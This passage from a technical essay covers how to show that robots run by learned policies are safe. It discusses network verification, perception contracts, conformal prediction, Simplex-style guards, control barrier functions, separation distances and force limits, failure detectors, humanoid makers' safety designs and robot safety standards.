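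The taxiing problem in the competition avoids pixels in another way. A second network, placed in front of the controller, generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two that vary the scenery. A verifier can then check every combination of the four numbers. But the proof applies only to images that the second network can generate, and a real runway may look different.

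The world model can also be wrong. Engineers can calculate the robot's braking distance from mechanics, but no comparable theory predicts how a worker will walk round a corner. The maker could allow for any human movement up to a maximum speed, but the proof might then hold only if the robot is already stationary when a person is close.

Even the mechanical part of a model may be simplified. For the drone in the competition, a small network approximates the physics, so the verifier's proof applies to that approximation. One of the four programs Sasaki and colleagues compare, immrax, treats a controller as reacting continuously even when the real one updates only at intervals.

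Scale is the most familiar obstacle. Dividing each of two inputs into four parts gave 16 boxes. Doing the same with 11 laser distances would give about 4.2 million, and with VGG-16's 150,528 pixel values, the number of boxes would have more than 90,000 digits. Verifiers can split on the ReLUs instead, but each uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce $2^{300}$ cases. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Good verifiers avoid most of the cases in practice, as the ACAS Xu results show, but they aren't guaranteed to.

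Faster verifiers could check larger networks, but even one that could handle a VLA with billions of parameters would still need a definition of a person and a model of how people move.

### Perception contracts

One way to work around the missing definition is to prove that the rest of the system is safe for any perception error up to a limit. Sayan Mitra and his colleagues at the University of Illinois call this limit a perception contract. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares it to driving with a speedometer that may be wrong by up to 5 miles per hour. The driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle at least 5 miles per hour below the speed limit.

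Suppose the warehouse robot needs 1.0 metre to stop and starts braking when its network estimates that a person is 1.5 metres away. If the contract limits the error in that estimate to 0.3 metres, the person is at least 1.2 metres away when braking starts, so the robot stops at least 0.2 metres short of someone standing still. The proof does not require an explanation of how the network recognises people.

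The network must still satisfy the contract. If it misses the crouching worker altogether, it violates the contract because it produces no estimate within 0.3 metres of the truth. Mitra told Quanta Magazine that his team can give a statistical guarantee of whether, and to what degree, a network stays within its limits. The complete argument therefore combines a proof about the controller with test results for the network.

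Mitra's group has used the method to prove the safety of lane-keeping systems for cars and landing systems for aircraft. In both tasks, perception produces a few numbers, such as the distance from the centre of the lane, so a limit on the error is easy to state. An acceptable error is harder to define when a robot is deciding whether a crate is safe to lift.

The division does make testing more productive. The maker can compare the network's estimates with measured distances thousands of times a day while a trained person walks in front of a stationary robot. A single error of more than 0.3 metres would reveal a weakness before anyone was hurt.

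### Conformal prediction and the limits of a theorem

Conformal prediction turns such measurements into a limit with a mathematical guarantee. The tester records $n$ errors and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the limit $q$ is the error in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the recorded errors and the next one, $e_{n+1}$, are exchangeable, then

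$$P(e_{n+1} \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The $n+1$ errors are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely, as it is when they are independent draws from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so its chance of being among the smallest $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ is at least $1-\alpha$. This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to a VLA as well as to a tiny controller.

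With 999 recorded errors and a miss rate of 1%, $q$ is the 990th smallest error. If $q$ is 0.28 metres, there is at least a 99% chance that the next estimate's error will be no more than 0.28 metres, which is within the contract. The theorem is exact, but its conclusion is much weaker than the one proved about the brakes, for several reasons.

The 99% is an average over all the sets of 999 errors the tester might have recorded. For the particular set she has, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. At a miss rate of 1%, a robot that makes ten estimates a second would exceed the limit about 360 times an hour. To guarantee a miss rate of one in a million, she would need at least 999,999 measurements, because $q$ has to be one of the errors she recorded.

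If workers are crouching in 1% of encounters, the network could miss every one of them and still satisfy a 99% guarantee. If the tester measured only people who were standing, the error on a crouching person is not exchangeable with the recorded errors, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Conformal prediction relies on a theorem, but it provides statistical evidence because it supports a claim about the proportion of cases drawn in the same way as the sample. The braking proof is a structural guarantee because it covers every input in the region, however often each one occurs. Ladner and colleagues describe two competition programs, NNV and n2v, that include conformal methods for networks too large for their exact methods. Anyone who uses results from these programs in a safety case needs to know which method produced them.

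### A small network with the final decision

Another approach is to select the robot's actions with a network small enough to verify. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a system called FEARL, in which a large model summarises the camera image and the instruction as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A second network, with two layers of 32 neurons, combines this list with readings from a simple safety sensor and chooses the action.

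They verify only the small network, but for every list the large model could produce. For a safety sensor reading $s$, large-model output $z$ and small network $\pi_S$, the property is

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_S(s, z) \notin A_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for every } z$$

When the sensor reading is in the region $R$, the network must not output a forbidden action, whatever the large model has detected, correctly or incorrectly. This property refers only to distances, so it does not require a definition of a person in pixels.

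The indoor robot has a laser scanner that measures distance in 11 directions across the half-circle in front of it. The robot can turn left, turn right or go forward. One of its five safety properties forbids going forward when the three middle distances are all 0.2 metres or less. The others forbid turning towards nearby obstacles.

These properties are weaker than a guarantee that the robot will not hit anyone. Each covers a single decision, and none models motion. The robot decides every 0.25 seconds, and in that time a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.35 metres. Someone could therefore be outside the 0.2-metre zone at one decision and in contact with the robot before the next. As written, the rule about going forward also applies only when all three middle distances are short, so it may not cover a narrow obstacle, such as an ankle, that only one beam hits.

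The properties can conflict. If obstacles are close on both the left and the right, the properties together forbid all three actions, and the robot has no action for standing still. No training could make the network satisfy all the properties in that situation, so the list of requirements would have to change.

The certificate is partly statistical. The verifier tests random points to find regions that appear safe, and is designed to keep the unsafe share of their total volume to at most 0.5%, with 99.99% confidence. The sampling is sounder than in conformal prediction because the verifier draws its points from a known set of inputs, so the result doesn't depend on the warehouse resembling the sample. But the 0.5% is a share of volume, and the robot doesn't visit all parts of the input space equally often, so it may encounter unsafe inputs more often than that.

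Corsi and colleagues account for this with a bound on how often the robot breaks a safety property:

$$\text{violation rate} \le \rho \, \bar{d} \, \mu$$

Here $\rho$ is the 0.5%, $\mu$ is the certified share of the input space, and $\bar{d}$ is the robot's highest concentration in any part of that space, as a multiple of what an even spread would give. For the indoor robot with a VLA, the certified share was 91.2%. If the robot visited all parts of the input space equally often, the bound would be about 0.46%. If it spent its time in a few parts and $\bar{d}$ were 100, the bound would be 46%, which is nearly useless. Such a concentration is plausible because there are at least 11 inputs.

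Outside the certified region, a run-time guard checks the small network's choices and replaces any unsafe ones. With the guard, the simulated robots broke no safety property. A real robot completed 18 runs without a collision with the guard on, but collided in 27.8% of runs with it off. These results are good evidence that the guard helps, but 18 runs without a collision only support a collision rate below about 15%.

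The proof also starts from the sensor's readings, which may not match the robot's surroundings. When the real scanner gets no valid reading in some direction, the software records the maximum distance, 3 metres. If a surface doesn't return the laser light, the robot therefore treats it as open floor, and the certificate permits it to drive forward. Recording zero would be more cautious, but the robot might then stop whenever a reading was missing.

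FEARL is still better than verifying nothing. In the part of the input space where the property truly holds, a hallucination in the VLA can't make the small network choose a forbidden action. For the warehouse robot, this could help protect people in the aisles from the wheels. It would do little to prevent dropped crates, because no simple set of distances shows whether a grip is secure. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, using the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table.

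### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

The Guaranteed Safe AI research programme aims to extend this kind of proof to powerful AI systems. Its supporters want each system to come with a model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a proof that the system satisfies that statement if the model is right.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, objects that models of physical systems produce estimates, not guarantees. He argues that engineers' estimates of how likely a drone is to crash or a bridge to fail usually come more from experience with similar systems than from calculation in advance. Building codes do rest partly on past designs, but Dickson understates what calculation adds, because it also covers loads that no one has tried.

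Supporters reply that every branch of engineering has precise models, built from physics and experiments, and that proofs can make the calculations with those models exact. They also accept that a model can fail at a level below the one it describes. For example, an attacker can change the contents of some computer memory cells by repeatedly reading neighbouring ones, which is impossible in the usual model of a digital circuit. A correct proof based on that model doesn't protect the computer from this attack.

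The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends a narrower version of the programme. It proposes building a guarantee in layers. The lowest layer is an operating-system core whose code has been proved free of certain faults. The next is a set of sensors with known failure rates, followed by driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A car that follows these rules will not cause a crash if its sensors are right and other road users obey the law. Simple, verified code would keep the neural network's commands within the rules.

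The essay states that its proof is conditional. Its definition of safety also excludes crashes that other people cause, including those in which a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road away from a crossing. This is reasonable for assigning blame, since no car can avoid every reckless driver, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a robot is safe enough to share an aisle with staff. Workers step out from behind shelves without looking, and an employer who knows this can't leave it out of the risk assessment.

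Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argues more fundamentally that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because the system would have to know perfectly when it was facing something new. A network can detect novelty only if its internal representation separates unfamiliar things from familiar ones, and he believes no one can guarantee that it will. He also points out that a self-driving car has to predict how toddlers, deer and new kinds of personal transport will move on the road.

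Dietterich is right about proofs with no conditions, but the essay doesn't claim to offer any. He has suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. The two sides therefore agree about the logic and differ mainly on how much the remaining assumptions leave unproved.

Whether a proof's assumptions hold depends on where the robot works as well as on the technology. A warehouse operator can keep out animals and children, limit the robot's speed and fix the layout of the shelves, while a carmaker has to accept whatever is on the road. Removing an assumption can also move the risk elsewhere. FEARL does not assume that the VLA perceives the scene correctly, but it relies on a scanner that can report open floor where there is an obstacle. This is a good exchange because a scanner is much easier to test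 than a VLA, but only if someone tests it on dark clothing, glass doors and people crouching below the beam.

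## Limiting the policy with a simpler safety system

Because a scanner is easier to test than a vision-language-action model, many robot makers base their safety argument on a guard, a simpler component that limits or overrides the learned policy's commands. They leave the policy unproven and have to show only that the guard keeps the robot in a safe region, whatever the policy commands. The warehouse robot's scanner and brakes form a guard, as does the run-time check in FEARL that replaces unsafe actions.

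### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could install new control software without having to trust it. In normal conditions, a complex controller runs the system. There is also a simple controller that performs less well, but engineers can verify that it keeps the system safe. A monitor checks the system at every step, and a switch gives control to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747. Aerospace engineers call the general approach run-time assurance.

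The design depends on a recoverable region $R$. Every state in $R$ is safe, and from any of them the backup controller can keep the system inside $R$. If $F(x, u, w)$ is the state one step after the system carries out command $u$ in state $x$ under disturbance $w$, the switch follows this rule:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{policy}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{policy}}, w) \in R \text{ for every } w \in W \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

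Suppose the system starts in $R$. If the switch accepts the policy's command, the next state is in $R$ because the monitor has checked it. If the switch rejects the command, the next state is in $R$ because engineers chose $R$ to ensure this. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system never leaves $R$. The proof makes no assumption about the policy, which could be a network with billions of parameters or a random number generator.

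For the warehouse robot, the backup controller can simply brake. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 1 metre per second. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot may travel another 0.1 metres before the next check. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller when a stationary person is 0.3 metres away.

Calculating $R$ is the hard part for more complicated machines. The backup controller takes over when there is no danger if $R$ is too small, and too late if $R$ is too large. Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the policy, because a robot that resumes as soon as it is barely safe may lurch forward and brake repeatedly.

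### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the policy's command entirely, whereas a filter can change it by the smallest amount that keeps the robot safe. Many such filters use a control barrier function, a formula $h(x)$ that is positive when the robot is safely inside its permitted region, zero at the edge and negative outside. If the robot moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, the filter allows only commands $u$ that satisfy

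$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. $h$ can fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the edge. So $h$ at time $t$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never becomes negative. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's command among those that satisfy the inequality.

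Suppose the warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. Then $h = d - 0.5$, where $d$ is the robot's distance from the person in metres. If the robot drives straight towards the person at speed $v$, $h$ falls at the rate $v$, so the inequality becomes $v \le \alpha(d - 0.5)$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second when the person is 1.5 metres away, 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre, and 0.1 metres per second at 0.6 metres.

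The constant $\alpha$ must be small enough for the robot's brakes to keep it within the limit. A robot that follows this limit slows down at a rate of $\alpha v$, so with $\alpha = 3$ it would have to brake at 3 metres per second squared from full speed. Its brakes can reach only 2.5 metres per second squared, so the robot could not carry out the filter's commands and the proof would fail.

A more basic problem arises when a person walks towards the robot. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, with $\alpha = 1$, the limit becomes $v \le d - 2.1$. If the person is closer than 2.1 metres, the robot would have to back away, perhaps into a shelf or another worker. Engineers therefore usually settle for making sure the robot has stopped by the time anyone can reach it.

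Corsi and colleagues point out two drawbacks of filters and similar run-time shields. Finding a safe action can take too long when there are several constraints and the robot needs new commands many times a second. The safe action may also be a poor choice for the task, even if it is close to the original command. For example, if a worker stands in the middle of the aisle but leaves room to pass, the filter may stop the robot while the policy keeps commanding it forward.

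### The separation distance

To stop before a walking person reaches it, the robot must start reacting at a distance of at least

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s + C + Z$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $T_r$ is the guard's reaction time and $T_s$ is the time the robot takes to stop. $C$ allows for the person's reach and $Z$ for errors in measuring positions. The factor of one half applies because the robot brakes steadily, so its average speed while braking is half its initial speed.

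Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety standards commonly assume. The robot moves at 1 metre per second, its guard reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers $1.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8$ metres, while the robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres during braking. The total is 1.1 metres before adding the two allowances.

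The allowances can double that distance. For horizontal beams like the robot's, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard on positioning safety sensors, set $C$ at 1.2 metres minus 0.4 times the beam's height, with a minimum of 0.85 metres. Lowering the beam from 1 metre to 0.2 metres would help the scanner detect a crouching worker, but would raise $C$ from 0.85 to 1.12 metres, because people can lean further over a low beam. With 0.1 metres for measurement error, the robot would then have to react to anyone within about 2.3 metres.

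Driving more slowly shortens the distance considerably. With the same brakes and reaction time, the distances before allowances are:

| Robot speed (metres per second) | Time to stop (seconds) | Separation distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.44 |

A guard can use these figures to slow the robot gradually as someone approaches, which interrupts work less than a full stop.

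The calculation also shows why the guard should not have to wait for the policy. If the robot could respond only after completing a 0.4-second sequence of actions, the reaction time would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds and the distance from 1.1 to 2.1 metres. The response would also depend on the policy recognising the person.

The example assumes a walking pace. If the guard reacted at 1.1 metres, someone running at 3 metres per second would meet the robot while it was still moving at about 0.5 metres per second. The maker can use a higher approach speed for people in the formula or forbid running in the aisles, which only works if people obey.

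### Limiting force instead of distance

A robot that hands things to people, or works at the same bench, can't stop whenever they come within two metres. Its designers can instead allow contact but make the robot too slow, light or weak to cause injury. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives force limits for different parts of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot presses the person against something, and 280 newtons for a brief impact that the person can recoil from.

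The specification also includes a simple model for converting an impact limit into a speed. It treats the robot and the struck body part as two masses with a spring between them. The highest permitted speed is then

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{m k}}, \qquad m = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

where $m_H$ is the mass of the body part, $m_R$ is the effective moving mass of the robot and $k$ is the stiffness of the body part. For the chest, the specification uses 40 kilograms and 25,000 newtons per metre. An empty arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms could move at up to 0.63 metres per second. With a 20-kilogram crate in its grip, the limit would fall to 0.43, and for a whole 300-kilogram robot rolling forward it would be 0.30. The warehouse robot would therefore have to drive at less than a third of its normal speed if its maker wanted to allow the wheels to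 carry it into someone's chest. It makes more sense to use a separation distance for the wheels and force limits for the arms.

Mechanical design can make low forces easier to achieve. The hands of NEO, a humanoid for the home, have tendon drives with gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1, according to 1X's *NEO's Hands*. Each finger yields when pushed and measures the force of the push. The low ratios help it yield because the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio. At 100:1, the same motor would resist a push with a hundred times as much inertia as at 10:1.

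1X also lists a soft body, joints that can't pinch and a head injury criterion below 250. The head injury criterion is a score from car crash testing that combines how strongly the head accelerates and for how long. US car regulations allow up to 700 for an average-sized male dummy. A low score is good evidence about blows to the head under the test conditions, but it doesn't measure injuries to an eye or a trapped finger. NEO's hands have a listed top speed of 8 metres per second, so the speed and point of impact in the test matter a great deal.

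### How the guard changes the safety case

With a guard, the claim that the warehouse robot won't drive into people depends on a scanner, a short program and a set of brakes rather than on the policy. Manufacturers know from tests and service records how often such scanners and brakes fail, and engineers can review every line of the program.

Suppose that, per million hours, the scanner fails dangerously 0.10 times, the computer that runs the program 0.05 times and the brakes 0.15 times. The guard then fails dangerously about 0.3 times per million hours. That would meet performance level d in the machinery standard ISO 13849, which allows between 0.1 and 1 dangerous failures per million hours. Even if the policy drove at people all day, so that every guard failure immediately injured someone, these failures would cause about 0.3 injuries per million hours, below the warehouse limit of one.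 Showing the same rate by running the robots would take about 10 million hours without an injury.

The calculation also stays valid when the maker retrains the policy, as long as the new policy can't alter or bypass the guard, whereas a count of injury-free hours would have to start again.

But the 0.3 covers only broken parts, not situations the designers overlooked. Suppose the policy would hit someone once every 100 hours without a guard, and one in a thousand of those people is crouching below the beam. The robot would injure ten people per million hours even if every part worked. More reliable brakes wouldn't change that figure, so the maker has to find such gaps through hazard analysis.

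### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A wheeled robot is usually safe once its brakes are on and its motors are off, but a two-legged robot falls over without power. Cutting the power near a person could be much more dangerous than leaving it on. Digit 5, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If it toppled like a rigid pole, it would release about 1,100 joules and its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. When it walks at 1 metre per second, its kinetic energy is about 65 joules.

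Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of Digit that had a safety controller outside the robot and fell when communication was lost. Later versions had a dedicated safety computer on board and a controlled stop, which brings the robot to rest before cutting the power. Agility still kept every deployed robot behind physical barriers, because these measures were not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby.

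A walking robot can't always stop without taking another step. In a common simplified model of walking, a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, moving at 1 metre per second, can come to rest only by putting a foot 0.30 metres in front of its centre of mass. If its toes reach only 0.12 metres in front of the centre of mass, it can stop without another step only from speeds below about 0.4 metres per second. The backup controller therefore has to choose where to step, and it needs working motors, power and balance sensors to do so, so these all become part of the safety function.

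Sitting down first would remove most of the energy of a fall, but if it took two seconds, a person could walk 3.2 metres in the meantime. The guard would have to detect people from further away or keep the robot balancing safely while they passed. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports robotics executive Melonee Wise's point that wheeled warehouse robots achieve safety mainly by avoiding contact and stopping at a distance, but humanoids have to balance and touch things to do their work.

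Most of the 121 studies reviewed in Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) concentrated on physical safety, including control methods for handling falls and hardware faults. Fewer dealt with standards, so a maker may find several methods for keeping a robot upright but no accepted way to show that one of them is reliable enough.

### Knives and hot liquids

Force limits protect people only if the robot touches them with something blunt. A sharp knife can cut skin with a few newtons, a small fraction of the 140 allowed on the chest, so the arm could meet every limit in the specification and still cause a serious wound.

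The emergency stop can itself cause harm if the robot is carrying hot liquid. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared tilts the surface of a liquid by about 14 degrees. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, the liquid rises about 1 centimetre at the front edge, and further if it sloshes. Braking at 1 metre per second squared would reduce the rise to 0.4 centimetres, but the robot would take one second to stop, and the separation distance, before allowances, would grow from 1.1 to 2.4 metres.

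A guard can apply different limits only if it receives information about what the robot is holding. Recognising a knife from camera images would bring back the problem the guard was meant to avoid, and *HazardArena* showed in tests that policies trained only on safe tasks can't be relied on to take the necessary precautions themselves. The maker can often use simpler remedies, such as requiring lids on cups and sheaths on blades, giving each approved tool an electronic tag that sets the guard's limits, or excluding dangerous objects from the operating conditions. These remedies suit a factory with a fixed set of tools better than a home where someone may ask the robot for a bread knife.

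### Guards that depend on a neural network

A basic laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface but can't distinguish a person from a shelf. This is enough for a robot that keeps clear of everything, but one that reaches into shelves needs a safety system that treats people differently from shelves, which usually requires a neural network.

NVIDIA describes one design, Halos for Robotics, in a technical post. A neural network running on the main processor detects and tracks people in images from cameras mounted around the site. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. A program with a small number of fixed states determines when to stop or slow the robot. It runs on a part of the chip with its own power supply, clock and connections. NVIDIA rates that part as suitable for SIL 3, the second-highest of four safety levels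 in the standard IEC 61508.

The rating supports the claim that the robot will stop when the program receives a report of a person. It doesn't show that the network will report a worker in dark clothing behind a pallet, which still has to be tested in trials.

But these trials are easier than those for a whole policy. Whether someone is within two metres has a correct answer, and testers can check it with recorded images and a stationary robot. The maker can also keep the detection network fixed while it retrains the policy, so the evidence accumulates. If the policy would hit someone once every 100 hours without a guard, the network may miss at most one person in 10,000 to meet the warehouse limit. By the rule of three, about 30,000 independent and representative encounters without a miss would support that claim. If a new policy would hit someone every hour without the guard, about 3 million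 such encounters would be needed.

The check for unfamiliar images helps when a lamp fails or steam covers a lens. It can't guarantee safety, because it may miss a new situation. This is Dietterich's objection to proofs of safety in an open world.

NVIDIA's main example is riskier than an extra layer of detection because it temporarily switches off a forklift's onboard safety functions. Autonomous forklifts often stop inside lorry trailers because their own sensors misidentify the walls and cargo as obstacles. Once the external cameras confirm that nobody is in the loading area, the system switches the onboard functions off. It switches them back on when someone enters or the monitor detects poor images. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept.

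If this system wrongly reports that an area is empty, it disables the other sensors, whereas an ordinary guard would leave them working. NVIDIA concludes that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension", but the tension remains and now depends on the accuracy of the cameras and network. The design may still be good if workers would otherwise switch off the forklift's sensors themselves.

### Guards that stop the robot too often

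Suppose the warehouse guard processes ten images a second and wrongly detects a person in one image out of 1,000. It would stop the robot unnecessarily about 36 times an hour. The maker could require three detections in a row before stopping, but the robot would then react 0.2 seconds later, which adds about half a metre to the separation distance. This requirement might not remove many false alarms either, because the guard may mistake an object such as a coat on a hook for a person in every image.

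Workers under pressure to meet targets may cover a sensor or leave the robot in maintenance mode. If they disabled the guard this way 1% of the time, and the unguarded policy hit someone once every 100 hours, the robot would injure about 100 people per million hours, compared with the 0.3 calculated for broken parts.

The designers of the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system took this danger seriously. The system takes over and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to impede the pilot and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would have switched off a system that interfered with normal flying.

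Makers can estimate before deployment how often the guard will interrupt the policy. Corsi and colleagues prove that FEARL's guard is active for at most $\bar{d}\,(1 - \mu)$ of the time, where $\mu$ is the certified share of the input space and $\bar{d}$ again measures how unevenly the robot visits that space. With 91.2% certified, the bound is 8.8% for a robot that visits all parts equally. If $\bar{d}$ is 12, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Developers can lower the bound by enlarging the certified region. In simulation, the guard overrode few actions and reduced performance only slightly.

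For the warehouse robot, slowing down early and planning routes away from busy aisles would reduce the number of stops. The maker should also record how long the guard is off, since a safety case that assumes it is always on would otherwise be wrong without anyone noticing.

### Learned failure detectors

The warehouse robot's guard does not prevent a bad grip. A learned failure detector might help by monitoring the policy and warning when the current attempt appears to be failing.

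Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents a detector called Sentinel that needs no examples of failure. It has two parts, for two kinds of failure. The first part looks for erratic behaviour. Because a policy plans again after carrying out $K$ of its $H$ actions, two successive plans overlap by $H - K$ actions. Sentinel measures how much they disagree:

$$s_t = D\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, g),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{t+K}, g)\bigr)$$

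The distance $D$ compares the two probability distributions over the overlapping actions, rather than single plans, because a policy may choose at random between two good grasps. Sentinel adds up the scores during an attempt and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Testers set this threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful attempts.

A robot can also move steadily towards the wrong place while its plans remain consistent with each other. To detect such failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about pictures, to check from images of the attempt whether the robot is making progress. This check is slower, so it suits failures that develop gradually.

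Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on policies that generate actions from random noise. Simulated robots pushed a T-shaped block, covered an object and closed a box, and a real robot pushed in a chair. The two parts of Sentinel together detected 18% more failures than either part alone, which supports treating the two kinds of failure separately.

SAFE, which Qiao Gu and colleagues published in 2025, is a small network that reads a VLA's internal activity and outputs a single score for how likely the attempt is to fail. They trained it on successful and failed attempts at some tasks and tested it on others, using OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and its variant $\pi_0$-FAST, in simulation and on real robots. It balanced accuracy and early warning better than the other detectors they tried. This suggests that a VLA's internal activity contains signs of failure that are similar across tasks, which is plausible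 given the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, in which policies encoded the requested object but reached for another one.

Both detectors can help a robot stop or ask for assistance, but only trials can show how many failures they miss. The conformal threshold in Sentinel limits false alarms on successful attempts like those used to set it, but it doesn't limit missed failures. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 5% of failures, testers need 59 failures with an alarm in every one.

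The warehouse maker would have trouble collecting 59 drops. Its 2,000 trials produced none, so it would have to cause them deliberately, perhaps by greasing the crates or overfilling them, and those drops may differ from the ones that occur in use. If the detector catches real drops at least as often as staged ones, the maker can multiply the two bounds. At most 0.15% of deliveries would involve a failing grip, and the detector would miss at most 5% of those, so at most about one delivery in 13,000 would have an undetected failure. Since each bound has 95% confidence, the combined claim has at least 90%. This is much better than one in 670, but still far from the maker's one in 100,000.

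The alarm also has to come in time. A crate that slips from a height of 1 metre lands in 0.45 seconds, so a warning after it leaves the gripper is useless. A detector that reads the policy's internal activity may also share its blind spots. If the policy's network represents a crouching worker and a sack in the same way, SAFE cannot distinguish them.

### How humanoid makers divide the work

Agility Robotics gives the clearest account of the division between safety hardware and learned software. The onboard safety computer in its earlier robots could intervene if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. A company product announcement also describes an emergency-stop button and a communication protocol that carries stop signals and other safety-critical data between devices. Barriers protected people from the remaining danger, so the robots didn't need to detect anyone.

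Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without the barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, then stops or sits down if necessary. Lights and sounds warn people before it moves. A separate safety controller applies the limits when someone comes too close, which can keep a bad command from the learned policy from reaching the motors. The person detection will run on NVIDIA's safety platform, so the controller will depend on a neural network.

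NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that its inspection laboratory would check Digit's safety software and AI components before an outside body certifies them. Outside certification is important because NVIDIA also supplies the platform. Agility requires developers to measure how well AI in a safety function performs and how it fails, and to monitor it in use for new conditions and declining accuracy.

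Boston Dynamics makes a similar division in Atlas, a 90-kilogram humanoid that can briefly lift 50 kilograms, according to its specification sheet (Boston Dynamics, 2026). An onboard safety system detects people and vehicles, and the robot pauses when someone comes within a set radius. Padding and a design with few pinch points reduce the harm if it touches someone. The company's product announcement gives neither the radius nor the rate at which the system misses people. Agility's account also omits the miss rate, although the safety of a robot without barriers depends on that number more than on almost any other.

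1X relies more on the robot's physical design. NEO's soft covering and low-inertia drives make collisions less harmful even if its software fails to recognise a child. This suits a home, where the robot can't stay far from people, but it doesn't protect them from a hot pan in the robot's hand.

Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. If nobody had been injured in that time, the rule of three would support a claim of at most one injury per 22,000 hours. But those hours came from earlier models working behind barriers. They provide evidence about how well the barriers work and how reliably the machines run, and almost no evidence about whether Digit 5 will detect a person standing next to it.

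## What standards, laws and researchers agree on

As of September 2026, no published international standard covered a humanoid such as Digit 5 walking among people in a factory. Existing standards and laws cover parts of that robot and of the warehouse robot. They largely agree on how a maker should show that a robot is safe, but seldom specify how safe it has to be.

### The documents and where they stand

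ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, divides robots mainly by where they work. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in workplaces that the public can't enter. Part 1 of the current edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine because many hazards depend on the tool it holds and the space around it. Part 2 covers the finished application.

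ISO 13482 covers service robots, such as those in homes and shops. The final draft of its new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, entered the approval stage in July 2025. An earlier draft (2024) has a clause on autonomous decisions and new clauses on cyber security and riding in lifts. It includes a footnote instructing makers to check whether the figures in ISO 13855, the source of the reach allowance in the separation distance, suit elderly people and children.

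None of these standards fully covers a robot that has to balance. According to BSI, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, excludes balancing machines. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would fill the gap, but it was still at the committee stage in June 2026. It leaves out homes, public places and dangerous loads such as acids. A later Part 2 will cover how companies integrate the robots into a workplace. The German standards body DIN lists a European version that began in January 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on 21 September that neither ISO 25785-1 nor the new ISO 13482 had been published.

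The warehouse robot can stand without power, so ISO 25785-1 doesn't apply to it. It combines a driverless truck with two industrial arms. The United States has a standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08. According to ANSI, a part issued in 2026 sets out what users must do to operate these robots safely.

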